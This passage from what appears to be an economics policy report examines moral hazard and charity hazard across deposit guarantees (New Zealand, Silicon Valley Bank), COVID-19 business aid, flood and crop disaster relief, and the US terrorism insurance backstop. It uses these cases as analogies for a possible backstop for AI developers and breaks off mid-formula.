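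Not all of the cost came from moral hazard. Many New Zealand finance companies had failed before the guarantee existed, and some that joined it probably already held bad loans. The rapid growth in deposits is better evidence of moral hazard, because savers would have been unlikely to send so much new money to weak companies without a guarantee. Treasury Secretary Gabriel Makhlouf replied that officials had considered further restrictions but could not find any likely to produce a better result, according to interest.co.nz. Provost also accepted that the scheme had achieved its main aim of maintaining confidence.

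International evidence gives some reason to doubt that such broad guarantees are worth their cost. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt describe Honohan and Klingebiel's study of 40 banking crises, in which unlimited guarantees for depositors significantly increased the cost to governments without shortening the crises or reducing lost output. However, governments may offer the broadest guarantees in the worst crises, so the severity of those crises could explain some of the higher cost.

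The New Zealand scheme closed at the end of 2011, but people still had reason to expect another. According to Vaughan, the Treasury later said it would impose tougher terms if it had to bring the guarantee back. New Zealand introduced a permanent scheme in July 2025, with a limit of NZ$100,000 per depositor at each institution and levies on the institutions it covers.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The American scheme had operated for almost 90 years when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank's customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors. Many kept millions of dollars in a single account, and about 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed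 the bank on March 10. They closed Signature Bank in New York two days later.

If Gropp and Vesala's model described Silicon Valley Bank's depositors well, they should have disciplined the bank strictly, because so much of its funding was exposed to loss. Instead, most of them kept their money there until March 2023 and then tried to withdraw it within hours. They may have expected a rescue, or start-up founders may have had little time or skill to study a bank's accounts. Exposure to loss encourages people to be careful only when they can judge the risk and act on it early.

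US law normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank in the cheapest way, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. An exception applies when doing so would threaten the wider financial system. On March 12, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen invoked the exception on the recommendation of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards and after consulting the president. The FDIC then protected every depositor at both banks in full. The banks' shareholders and some of their other creditors were not protected.

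The exception let officials pay uninsured depositors but did not entitle those depositors to payment, so protection above $250,000 was an implicit backstop. In March 2024 the FDIC estimated the losses from the two failures at $22.5 billion. About $19.2 billion (85 percent) came from protecting uninsured depositors. After ninety years of explicit insurance, the government was willing to cover much larger sums than it had promised.

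### How other banks paid

A law Congress passed before the 2023 failures requires the FDIC to recover any loss caused by the exception through a special charge on banks or, with the Treasury's agreement, their parent companies. This recoupment is separate from the regular premiums. *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023), the FDIC rule that set the charge, put the amount to recover at $16.3 billion.

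The charge applied to each banking group's uninsured deposits above $5 billion, as of December 31, 2022. The rate was 0.0336 percent a quarter for eight quarters, so a group with $105 billion of uninsured deposits owed $33.6 million a quarter. The FDIC (2023) expected 114 banking organizations to pay. It reasoned that large and regional banks had gained most from the rescue because they were most vulnerable to runs by uninsured depositors.

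Estimates of the loss kept changing as the FDIC wound up the failed banks. By September 2025, the part to be recovered from banks through a special assessment was $16.7 billion (Felton, 2025, *Interim Final Rule on Special Assessment Collection*). FDIC staff proposed cutting the rate for the final collection quarter to 0.0297 percent to avoid collecting too much. They also proposed crediting banks later if the final loss was smaller than estimated, while the existing rule already allowed one more charge if it was larger. One uncertainty was a $1.71 billion claim by SVB Financial Trust, the successor to the failed bank's parent company, which said it was also a depositor.

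By Lucas's test for the 2008 rescues, this was hardly a bailout at taxpayers' expense, since the government had a credible way to recover the money from the industry. But recoupment did little to correct the incentives that led to the failure. The charge was based on a bank's uninsured deposits, which are at best a rough guide to its chance of failing. Those deposits were measured as of a past date, so no bank could reduce its charge by becoming safer. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost their investment, but its uninsured depositors got full protection without paying for it.

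Some banks tried to reduce their charge by revising down the uninsured deposits they had reported. In July 2023, two months after proposing the charge, the FDIC warned that some banks had done this incorrectly. A bank that expects another special charge might also hold fewer uninsured deposits, which would make it less vulnerable to a run. That incentive is probably weak, because nobody knows when the next charge will come or how the FDIC will calculate it.

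### What depositors did next

The rescue did not convince everyone that uninsured deposits were safe. Depositors withdrew around $100 billion from First Republic, another regional bank with wealthy customers, much of it after the government had protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. Many people moved money to the largest banks, which the government seemed more certain to rescue. On March 21 Yellen said that the government could take similar action for smaller banks if runs threatened to spread, but she did not promise to cover all deposits. First Republic failed on May 1. JPMorgan Chase bought it and took over all its deposits, so its uninsured customers also lost nothing.

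Depositors at First Republic evidently thought a rescue was possible at most, and even a small chance of loss is a good reason to leave when moving money takes minutes. An implicit backstop can therefore fail to stop a run and still cost a great deal afterwards. It may also have weakened market discipline before the run, but it is impossible to tell from depositors' behavior in March 2023 whether they had been relying on a rescue or simply not paying attention.

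Government protection extended in a crisis tends to outlast it. Most of the special guarantees from the 2008 crisis have formally ended, but Demirgüç-Kunt, Kane and Laeven found that deposit insurance limits remained above their earlier levels, and they raised concerns about implicit coverage. According to *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, the 2023 rescues reopened the debate over whether the United States should explicitly insure all deposits. Full explicit coverage would give depositors a firm reason not to run and let the FDIC charge for the protection beforehand. It would also remove any remaining reason for large depositors to avoid reckless banks, so supervisors and premiums would have to discourage recklessness instead.

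## Government aid during COVID-19

When governments ordered businesses to close in March 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, few owners had insurance that covered a pandemic, and no law entitled them to public money. Congress created a loan program for small businesses on March 27, and the money became available a week later. Most borrowers never had to repay it.

### What private insurance covered

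Business interruption insurance replaces income a company loses while it cannot open. Insurers began excluding viruses from it after the 2003 SARS outbreak led to a $16 million payout to one Asian hotel chain, according to *Business Interruption and Business Owner Policy* by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. By the end of 2019, about 83 percent of US policies excluded viruses and 98 percent required physical loss for coverage, according to a nationwide survey of insurers cited in the NAIC's *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2023).

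Only 30 to 40 percent of small businesses buy business interruption insurance, according to *Pandemic Risk* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office. By November 2020, policyholders had made about 210,000 pandemic claims, and insurers had paid about 3,600 of them, roughly $420 million in total. Many businesses sued, but federal appeals courts sided with the insurers. Legislators in 16 states proposed making insurers pay under existing policies, but none of those bills passed.

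Some pandemic insurance was on sale before 2020. In May 2018 the broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the technology firm Metabiota launched PathogenRX, which would pay a preset sum if an outbreak met certain conditions. Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020) reported no sales, and GAO later counted one sale. The organizers of the Wimbledon tennis championships were rare in having pandemic insurance. They had paid around £1.5 million a year for 17 years and received £114 million when they canceled the 2020 tournament, according to Insurance Times.

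### The Paycheck Protection Program

The Paycheck Protection Program offered loans to companies with fewer than 500 employees, with exceptions for hotels, restaurants and some other industries. A company could borrow about ten weeks' payroll from a bank, up to $10 million, and the federal Small Business Administration guaranteed the loan. The company had to state that the pandemic had substantially affected it, but did not have to show a fall in revenue. If it kept its staff and their pay close to earlier levels and spent the money on permitted costs, the government would forgive the loan.

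Congress first provided $350 billion for Paycheck Protection Program loans. That money ran out within two weeks, and Congress added $320 billion in April 2020 and $285 billion in December. By mid-2021, banks had lent about $800 billion through the program, nearly 1,900 times what insurers had paid on business interruption claims by November 2020.

*The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much of the program's money paid for jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. About 94 percent of eligible employers, weighted by employment, took a loan, which left few similar companies to compare them with. The researchers therefore used payroll records from the company ADP to compare firms with 401–500 employees, which were usually small enough to borrow, with firms of 501–600, which were usually too large.

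Employment fell in parallel in the two groups until the loans began. A month later it had fallen about 4 percent less in the smaller firms, and the gap closed by September. After allowing for differences between industries and states, and for eligible firms that had not borrowed, Autor and colleagues estimated that a loan raised a company's employment by about 6 percent in mid-May. They assumed that this effect then faded steadily to zero by June 2021, which implies that the 2020 loans saved 1.98 million job-years, each equal to one worker employed for one year. Average pay and benefits for these jobs were about $58,200 a year, so:

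1.98 million × $58,200 ≈ $115 billion

That is 23 percent of the $510 billion that the program lent in 2020. Small firms might have needed the money more, so the researchers also compared companies with fewer than 50 employees that borrowed early with similar ones that borrowed late. Five weeks after approval, employment was about 12 percent higher at the early borrowers. Including this larger effect raises the estimate to 3 million job-years and $175 billion, or 34 percent of the amount lent.

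The remaining 66 to 77 percent benefited owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers. Companies spent much of it on wages, but for workers they would have kept anyway. Even the lower estimate may overstate the program's effect on jobs, because the researchers found no statistically significant effect after July 2020 but still counted some until June 2021. However, the calculation leaves out help with rent and other bills, which the program was also meant to provide.

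*Structure, Risk, and Access to Credit* (2025) found a much smaller effect on jobs, an increase of about 0.07 percent from April to September 2020, and a clearer improvement in borrowers' credit risk. It compared borrowers with matched firms that had no loan. Because so few eligible firms went without a loan, those that did may have been unusual in ways the matching missed.

### What speed and the lack of prior terms cost

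Autor and colleagues defend the decision to put speed first. In the last round, companies applying for a second loan had to show that they had lost revenue. Those loans went more often to places that had lost jobs, but the researchers could not detect any effect on employment, perhaps because the recovery was already well under way. A carefully targeted program that took months to set up could have done even less good in 2020.

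Germany could act quickly and still target its aid because it already had a short-time work program, Kurzarbeit. Under the program, an employer cuts workers' hours instead of laying them off, and the government covers part of the pay for the missing hours. During the pandemic, the subsidy for workers without children began at 60 percent of that pay and rose to 80 percent from the seventh month.

Suppose a company has ten workers who each earn €1,000 a week, and it halves their hours. It now pays them €5,000 a week in total, and the government adds about €3,000, which is 60 percent of the missing pay. A competitor with plenty of work gets nothing unless it cuts its own workers' hours. In the United States, a company with a payroll of $10,000 a week could have borrowed about $100,000, whether or not it had lost any customers.

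The American government also relied on banks that had little of their own money at stake. These banks tended to serve existing customers first, so larger companies generally got loans sooner. GAO cites an official estimate of $29 billion in improper payments under the program, which include both fraud and honest mistakes. By contrast, Belgium's €50 billion guarantee program gave banks a reason to check borrowers by making them bear all losses up to 3 percent of the money lent, half of the next 2 percent and a fifth of anything beyond that. If a tenth of the money had gone unpaid, the banks would have borne half of the €5 billion loss.

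As in the Samaritan's dilemma, Congress also loosened the terms of the American loans once enforcing them would have hurt people. Most companies already had their money by then. In June 2020, Congress lowered the share that a company had to spend on payroll from 75 to 60 percent and gave it 24 weeks instead of 8 to do so (Meier and Smith 2021, *The COVID-19 Bailouts*). Other changes excused many companies that had not kept all their workers. Congress later allowed borrowers to deduct expenses paid with forgiven loans, which cost about $100 billion in tax revenue. By July 2023 the government had forgiven loans worth $758 billion.

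### Airlines and other large companies

Airlines received more generous aid per employee. Congress provided $63 billion for airline payrolls through three laws, and the Treasury distributed $59 billion of it, according to CBO's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026). In return, the companies had to maintain employment, limit executive pay and stop paying dividends or buying back shares for a time.

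The largest recipients also had to issue the government $15 billion of low-interest notes, a form of debt. Those with publicly traded shares had to issue warrants as well, which let the Treasury buy shares at a fixed price and profit if the share price rose. Warrants can reduce moral hazard by making a rescue costlier for shareholders, but these were initially worth only about $1.5 billion, or 2.5 percent of the aid. The Treasury auctioned them for $483 million in 2024.

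A separate program offered up to $29 billion in loans to airlines and related businesses on stricter terms. Borrowers had to show they could not get credit elsewhere, and the Treasury tried to set interest rates that reflected each loan's risk. The Treasury lent less than $2 billion, while several airlines raised over $50 billion from private investors. This suggests many airlines could have managed with less public money, although the payroll grants had already reduced their need to borrow.

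The private money also depended partly on public support. The Federal Reserve said it would buy up to $500 billion of bonds directly from large companies, and the Treasury committed $50 billion to back the purchases. A companion facility bought bonds that investors already held, but the direct facility closed at the end of 2020 without buying any, probably because the promise to buy had made private investors willing to lend. The Mercatus Center's *The 2020 Bailouts Left Airlines, the Economy, and the Federal Budget* argued that airlines should have tried the capital markets first. That would have meant smaller grants, but the airlines would still have benefited from a public backstop.

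### Proposals for an explicit pandemic backstop

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which would have had the government share the cost of future pandemic claims. Participation would be voluntary, but insurers that joined would have to include pandemic coverage in all their business interruption policies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance and Unexpected Risks* (2020), once industry losses passed $250 million, each insurer would bear losses up to 5 percent of its premiums and the government would pay 95 percent of the rest. The program would be capped at $750 billion.

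An insurer with $10 billion in relevant premiums and $5 billion in pandemic claims would therefore pay the first $500 million and 5 percent of the remaining $4.5 billion, a total of $725 million. The government would pay almost $4.3 billion. Under the existing terrorism insurance program, on which Maloney modeled the bill, the same insurer would pay $2.6 billion.

The bill would have created an explicit backstop without charging insurers for it. An earlier draft had required the Treasury to collect premiums from insurers and put them in a fund, but the May draft dropped this requirement without replacing it, according to *Federal Pandemic Risk Reinsurance Program*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott. The bill as introduced also did not provide for recoupment after a pandemic. It had 30 sponsors, all Democrats, and died in committee (LegiScan, *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020*, 2020).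 Maloney introduced a new version in November 2021 (numbered H.R. 5823, according to Congressional Research Service (2021)), but by December 2023 the government had not adopted that or any rival proposal.

Insurers had reason to hesitate about covering pandemic losses. Four federal programs for small businesses paid out about $1.2 trillion during the pandemic, while American property and casualty insurers had about $1 trillion of capital to cover every kind of risk. Some in the industry told GAO that private insurers might take on 1 to 5 percent of the losses from a similar pandemic.

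It was also unclear who would buy the insurance. Accurate premiums would be very expensive. The aid of 2020 had made the insurance harder to sell, because companies that expected free aid again might not pay even subsidized premiums. The government could announce that it would help only insured companies, but GAO doubted that the government could keep to this during another pandemic.

No country appears to have a general, explicit backstop for businesses' pandemic losses. The United Kingdom came closest, with narrower schemes that it introduced after COVID-19 arrived. In July 2020 it announced a compensation scheme that film and television productions could pay a fee to join. In September 2021 it launched an £800 million program that ran for about a year and shared the risk of event cancellations with insurers.

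### Did expected aid make companies less prepared?

Restaurants cannot prevent a pandemic, so expecting aid could only have led their owners to save less, borrow more or go without insurance. Hospitals hit by an AI-enabled attack would be in a somewhat similar position, though they could have kept backups. The developer of the AI model might have prevented the attack, so the pandemic offers little evidence about how expecting aid would affect the developer's safety work.

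Pandemic insurance sold poorly before 2020. GAO cites research showing that people tend to underestimate rare disasters and think insurance against them costs too much, and this is a likelier explanation than charity hazard. Few owners can have been counting on business aid on this scale, because no earlier pandemic had led to it.

Airlines had more reason to expect a rescue because the government had helped them after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Critics pointed to share buybacks, in which a company returns money to investors by buying its own shares. A Bloomberg analysis found that US airlines had spent 96 percent of their free cash flow, roughly the cash left after running costs and investment, on buybacks over the previous decade.

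*Buyback Critics Are Not Letting the COVID-19 Crisis Go to Waste* (Fried and Wang, 2020) argues that this figure is misleading. The four largest airlines spent $43.9 billion on buybacks over the decade but raised $37.5 billion by issuing shares and debt. The difference, $6.4 billion, was only about 15 percent of their free cash flow. Together, the airlines held $15–20 billion in cash in the last five years, and Fried and Wang argue that companies should not hoard enough to survive every conceivable disaster.

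But borrowing to replace cash paid to shareholders does not restore a company's ability to absorb losses. An airline that buys back $1 billion of shares and then sells $1 billion of new ones is as strong as before. If it borrows the $1 billion instead, it has the same cash but owes $1 billion more. Fried and Wang's $37.5 billion figure combines new shares and new debt. Meier and Smith calculated what each airline paid to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, minus the money it raised by selling new shares.

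| Airline | Paid to shareholders, 2015–2019 | Payroll grants under the first aid law |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | $13.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| American | $13.0 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Southwest | $9.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| United | $8.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

These payments total about $45 billion, so the airlines cannot have replaced much of the money by issuing new shares in those five years. They had probably become more dependent on debt. This doesn't prove moral hazard, since many companies with no history of federal aid also bought back shares. Proof would require evidence that the airlines would have saved more or borrowed less if they had expected no rescue. Meier and Smith describe their results as only suggestive.

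The case for future moral hazard is stronger, because the aid protected the airlines' owners. Airline shareholders in 2020, like those of most banks that received TARP money, kept their stakes, except for a small share that went to the government through warrants. Shareholders of Bear Stearns and AIG had lost most of their money in 2008. Many airlines had gone through bankruptcy before, and CBO notes that without the aid large ones might have done so again, although not all at once. It warns that the aid may have given airlines less reason to prepare for the next shock.

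Some organizations did prepare for losses themselves afterwards, so they were evidently not relying on the government for everything. A major insurance broker reported a record increase in the number of captives in 2020, and the growth continued through 2022. Captives are insurance companies that businesses set up to cover their own risks. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which had collected $270 million from event insurance when it canceled its 2020 championships, founded one in March 2022. However, captives cover many risks besides pandemics, and some businesses had few other ways to get coverage because of rising premiums and new exclusions.

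## Disaster aid to flooded households and farmers

Floods and crop failures happen often enough that people exposed to them have some idea of how much the government will help. Researchers can therefore check whether people who receive or expect more aid buy less insurance, which they had little chance to do with the pandemic. These studies measure charity hazard most directly, although most cover insurance and only a few cover precautions.

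*Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner 2021) found that fewer than 60 percent of homeowners in high-risk US flood zones buy flood insurance, even though premiums are only about two-thirds of the cost of covering them. The rest may be relying on aid, but they may also underestimate the danger or be short of money, so low coverage alone does not prove charity hazard.

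### Federal grants and flood insurance in the United States

In *The Demand for Flood Insurance*, Browne and Hoyt (2000) studied purchases in US states from 1983 to 1993. They found that purchases rose with disaster aid, the opposite of what charity hazard predicts. They reasoned that a high risk of flooding may increase both.

Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2013), in *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?*, point out two more problems with that comparison. The aid figures included money for businesses and public bodies after every kind of disaster. And while aid can affect how much insurance people buy, insurance can also affect aid, because a well-insured area needs less of it.

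To isolate the effect of aid, Kousky and colleagues used instrumental variables, which change how much aid a place receives but affect insurance in no other way. They chose political variables because earlier research had found that the federal government spends more on disaster aid in election years and in states that could decide the election. Being a swing county doesn't make a place more likely to flood, so if people there cut their insurance after receiving unusually generous aid, the aid is probably the reason.

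The method would give misleading results if politics affected insurance other than through the grants. For example, a candidate who tours a swing county promising help might discourage people from insuring before any money arrives. That would still be charity hazard, but the study would overstate how much of it the grants caused.

The published version, *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (2018), used US data from 2000 to 2011. Grants reduced average coverage the following year by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3 percent. The average grant was $2,984, so households gave up more coverage than they had received in aid. The practical loss was small, however, because a household that lowers its coverage from $150,000 to $145,500 is worse off only in a flood that does more than $145,500 of damage.

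Grants had no effect on how many households had insurance, probably because the government requires aid recipients to buy a policy. This requirement is a version of the conditional help that would solve the Samaritan's dilemma, but it takes effect only after the first flood. The government's low-interest loans to flooded households had no systematic effect on insurance. People apparently don't treat money they must repay as a substitute for coverage.

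The effect also depended on the size of the grants. In the 2013 version, which studied only Florida, insurance coverage fell by nearly $18,700 in the quarter of zip codes with the largest average grants and rose by more than $20,500 in the quarter with the smallest. Kousky and colleagues suggest that people who receive small grants learn that they need insurance. The 3 percent average is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to a much more generous rescue.

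Other American results are mixed. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found that the number of policies in a county rose by 5.2 percent in the year after federal payouts, and their total insured value by 4.6 percent. But floods frighten people into buying insurance even without government aid. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities* found that being hit by a hurricane raised net purchases by 7.2 percent the next year, an effect that disappeared within three years. Aid recipients are also required to buy insurance, so purchases could rise after a payout even if the aid made people less willing to buy it.

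Wharton's *Characteristics of Insurance Purchasers* (2017) reports that households that had received federal disaster aid were less likely to carry flood insurance. This is weaker evidence of charity hazard than it seems, because federal grants cover uninsured losses and so go mainly to people who already had too little insurance. Many of them may have remained underinsured after receiving aid, rather than dropping coverage because of it.

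### Surer aid in Austria, less certain aid in Germany

Austria has had a tax-financed disaster fund since 1966, so households there can count on a modest payment after a flood. In the state of Tyrol, a commission decides each case and usually pays 20 to 30 percent of the current value of what was lost. Germany has no such fund. Its politicians decide what to give after each flood, so a household may get a great deal or nothing. In 2002 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, who was running for re-election, promised flood victims €400 million.

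Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Insurance*, use a model to show why the surer payment may discourage insurance more. A household is indifferent between buying full insurance and relying on aid when

u(W − pL) = p · u(S) + (1 − p) · u(W)

Here W is the household's wealth, L is the loss from a flood, p is the yearly chance of a flood, and S is the wealth that aid guarantees the household after one. The function u measures how much the household values a given level of wealth. The left side describes a household that pays a fair premium, pL, and bears no other loss. The right side describes a household that goes uninsured and relies on aid if a flood comes.

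Suppose a household has €400,000 and faces a 1 percent yearly chance of a flood that would cost it €300,000. Fair insurance costs €3,000 a year. If utility u is the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption, the household drops its insurance once guaranteed aid exceeds about €88,000, or 29 percent of the loss. If it sees only an even chance of getting any aid, it keeps its insurance unless the payment would exceed about €255,000. The expected aid at that threshold is about €128,000, more than the guaranteed amount, because the household might get nothing.

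Raschky and colleagues tested this with telephone interviews in Tyrol, Austria, and neighboring Upper Bavaria, Germany, in places that had flooded in 2005. Interviewers asked what people would pay for full coverage against natural hazards and whether they considered flood relief the government's job. Among the 223 respondents with complete answers, those who considered it the government's job would pay roughly half as much as other respondents in Germany and roughly a tenth as much in Austria. The gap between the countries was smaller and only weakly significant under a more conventional statistical method, but the data violated that method's assumptions.

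This is weak evidence for such a large difference. Only about 65 respondents were Austrian, and about 49 people in the two countries together considered relief the government's job. They said what the government should do, which may differ from what they expect it to do. The survey also recorded what people said they would pay, and some may have named a low figure to show that they preferred public aid. People who had received relief before were, if anything, willing to pay more, which fits the Florida finding that people learn to insure from receiving small grants.

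Experiments have not settled how government relief affects demand for flood insurance. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (2019) found that both certain and risky government compensation reduced demand. Researchers also offered students in Mannheim, Germany, and residents of flood-prone parts of Dornbirn, Austria, either guaranteed partial relief or full relief that might not come. The kind of relief made no difference to how much insurance they bought.

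Even in Austria, flood victims have no legal right to a particular amount of aid. The Climate Change Centre Austria (CCCA 2025) reports that the fund appears to cover 20 to 50 percent of damage, and has covered all of it after some disasters. Only 10 to 25 percent of Austrian households have flood insurance, and CCCA lists the expectation of public aid among the reasons, along with cost and underestimation of the risk. Households could expect aid fairly dependably in Austria and much less so in Germany, but neither country gave them an explicit backstop with stated terms.

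If dependable aid does discourage insurance more, that is a reason not to turn an implicit backstop into an explicit one without charging for it. Some people now protect themselves because they doubt aid will come, and a written promise would remove that doubt. A strict limit could offset this where people had expected more than the limit allows, as seems to have happened when some European countries adopted deposit insurance. Charging for the backstop would also help, since people could no longer treat it as free insurance. But the charge would reward people for becoming safer only if it were based on their risk, and political pressure can keep any official price too low, as it has with American flood insurance.

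### Farmers who expect a bailout

Farmers are more like large companies than households are, because they insure a business. They also often have to consider both crop insurance and a history of government aid. Raschky and colleagues cite a survey by van Asseldonk, Meuwissen and Huirne (2002), which asked 305 Dutch crop growers about a hypothetical insurance scheme run jointly by the government and private insurers. Growers who believed the government would provide disaster aid were significantly less likely to want to join.

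Deryugina and Kirwan (2018), in *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?*, studied insurance decisions in American agriculture, where Congress had repeatedly voted disaster payments on top of subsidized crop insurance. They found that expecting a bailout led farmers to buy substantially less insurance and spend less on inputs, and that their crop revenue fell afterwards. This goes further than the flood studies because it suggests that expected aid changed how people ran their farms as well as how they insured them. Using fewer inputs is still different from neglecting safety, because a farmer who spends less on a crop may be making less effort but may also have less to lose if the harvest fails.

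### Insured households often take more precautions

Lower insurance coverage is not evidence of less prevention. A household that drops its insurance may still move its electrical equipment above flood level, and may even have more reason to, because it now bears more of the damage itself. Moral hazard would make insured households less careful than uninsured ones.

Surveys mostly find the reverse. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*, applied four statistical models to survey data from Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard. Hudson and Berghäuser (2022), in *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data*, followed German households over time and found that insured households remained more likely to have flood-proofing. *Insurance, public assistance, and household flood risk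 reduction* found the same overall pattern among 1,849 households in Austria, England and Romania, and suggests that insurers' conditions, discounts and advice may be part of the reason.

Another likely reason is that cautious people both insure and protect their homes, so the surveys don't prove that insurance makes anyone more careful. They do suggest that any moral hazard among households is too weak to outweigh this difference between cautious and careless people.

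The link between insurance and precaution also depends on the type of precaution. *The presence of moral hazard regarding flood insurance and German private businesses* (Hudson and Thieken, 2022) describes a survey of more than 1,000 New York City homeowners after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Insured homeowners had taken more long-term precautions, such as using water-resistant building materials, but were less likely to take emergency measures, such as putting out sandbags, once a flood was imminent.

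Paid insurance also differs from free aid because insurers can penalize carelessness and governments seldom do. In the New York survey, homeowners who had received federal disaster aid were less likely to combine insurance with long-term precautions. Raschky and colleagues also cite Botzen, Aerts and van den Bergh (2009), who found that government compensation can discourage people from protecting their homes. Evidence that insured people remain careful therefore doesn't show that people who expect free aid will too.

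### How far the results apply to large companies

Hudson and Thieken looked for moral hazard in surveys of more than 1,000 German businesses flooded between 2002 and 2013. Insured businesses were not significantly less likely to have taken precautions beforehand or to take emergency measures during the flood. Before 2005, insured businesses were about 17 percentage points more likely than others to plan new precautions after a flood, but this difference disappeared in later floods.

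Hudson and Thieken interpret the change as possible moral hazard. But insured businesses in the later floods planned new precautions about as often as uninsured ones. Insurance was no longer associated with extra effort, but there was no clear sign that insurance reduced it. Businesses had also become better prepared by then, so they had fewer precautions left to add.

About 87 percent of these businesses were small or medium-sized, and the survey included no very large ones. German insurers told the researchers that they treat most businesses much like households when insuring them against floods, usually without inspecting the site, but negotiate special contracts with large industrial companies. A company's duty to pursue profit could make its moral hazard stronger than a household's, although managers may avoid risk to protect their own jobs.

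Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. In Raschky and colleagues' model, a risk-neutral company would drop fairly priced insurance if it expected any aid. It would also respond the same way to a guaranteed €50 million in aid as to an even chance of €100 million. The contrast between Austria and Germany may therefore matter less for a large AI developer than for a hospital or small business it might harm. An explicit promise of aid would still affect the developer if it raised the average amount the developer could expect.

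Even with aid, households also have reasons to prevent flood damage. A family whose home floods may have to live elsewhere for months and may lose things that money cannot replace. An AI developer's precautions mostly protect other people, so the fact that many households stay careful is weak evidence that a developer expecting a bailout would too.

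## The September 11 attacks and the terrorism insurance programme

Within two weeks of the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress improvised a rescue, approving aid for the airlines and a fund for victims. In November 2002 it created an explicit backstop, a program in which the government shares insurers' losses from future terrorist attacks. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection.

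### Aid to the airlines

Before the attacks, analysts expected the airlines to lose $2–3 billion in 2001, and Congress was more interested in how they treated passengers than in helping them. Then the government grounded all flights for several days, and the airlines lost hundreds of millions of dollars a day. Eleven days after the attacks they had an $18 billion rescue package, as Lewinsohn recounts in *Bailing Out Congress* (2005). It included $5 billion in grants, $10 billion in loan guarantees, and $3 billion that the president could spend on aviation security.

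The grants covered losses that the attacks caused in 2001, up to a cap based on each airline's share of the industry's flying capacity. Of the money, $500 million was reserved for cargo carriers, so a passenger airline with a tenth of the capacity could get at most about $450 million. Officials held back half the money until airlines could document their losses, and demanded refunds from some that had claimed too much. In the end the government paid $4.6 billion.

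The loan guarantees were harder to get. Congress gave the decision to a board on which the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, both opponents of the bailout, could outvote the Transportation Department. An airline had to show that the country's aviation system needed it to survive. The board issued only six guarantees, totalling $1.56 billion. It turned down United, which went bankrupt. US Airways received a $900 million guarantee and still filed for bankruptcy twice in two years.

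The law also capped the airlines' liability for the attacks and created the Victim Compensation Fund. Families who accepted money from the fund gave up the right to sue the airlines, so aid to victims also protected the companies. The airlines were in much the same position as an AI developer would be if attackers misused its model. Terrorists had used the airlines' planes as weapons, and victims could argue that better security would have prevented the attacks.

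Lewinsohn doubts that the rescue made airlines careless. Executives knew that Congress was responding to an extraordinary event, and when the industry asked for more help in early 2002, Congress was hostile. Shares in the large, long-established airlines fell 73 percent between the reopening of the stock market after the attacks and October 2005. Lewinsohn also argues that the law did not commit the government to rescuing airlines after another catastrophe, but in 2020 they received far more aid than they had after the attacks.

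The liability cap could have weakened the incentive to prevent attacks more directly than the grants could, because it also covered future terrorism. However, the government soon took over passenger screening, so it no longer relied on the threat of lawsuits to make airlines do it well.

### Why insurers stopped covering terrorism

Before the attacks, standard business policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion at 2001 prices, and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, bore most of it. Reinsurers could not estimate the risk of another attack and largely stopped covering terrorism. By early 2002, 45 states had let insurers exclude terrorism from business policies.

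Before the September 11 attacks, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism coverage. After the attacks, it could buy only $150 million of coverage, for $6.9 million a year, or about 275 times as much per dollar of coverage (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, 2010).

Lenders often require insurance, so property developers warned that construction would stop. In a September 2002 survey by an industry group, they reported that the insurance shortage had stalled or canceled $15.5 billion of projects. But CBO concluded in 2005 that the new backstop had made little measurable difference to office construction or building jobs, though it added that other economic changes might have hidden a benefit (Webel, 2022, *Terrorism Risk Insurance*).

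### How the program divides a loss

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism coverage on terms similar to the rest of their policy. Businesses can refuse it, and the Act does not set the price. In return, the government pays part of the insurers' losses. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes the current terms:

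1. The Treasury secretary must certify the event as an act of terrorism. It must cause at least $5 million in losses, and the attackers must have been trying to coerce the American public or influence the government.
2. The government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the program covers.
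4. Above the deductible, the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20 percent.
5. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, the government pays no more, and neither do insurers that have met their deductibles.

Suppose an attack causes $60 billion of insured losses, about as much as September 11 in today's money. Insurers first pay their deductibles. The total depends on which insurers are hit, but Webel assumes for illustration that it is 30 percent of the loss, or $18 billion here. The government pays $33.6 billion of the remaining $42 billion, and insurers pay the other $8.4 billion, which brings their share to $26.4 billion.

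The government then recovers money through surcharges on business insurance. The amount it must collect, R, is

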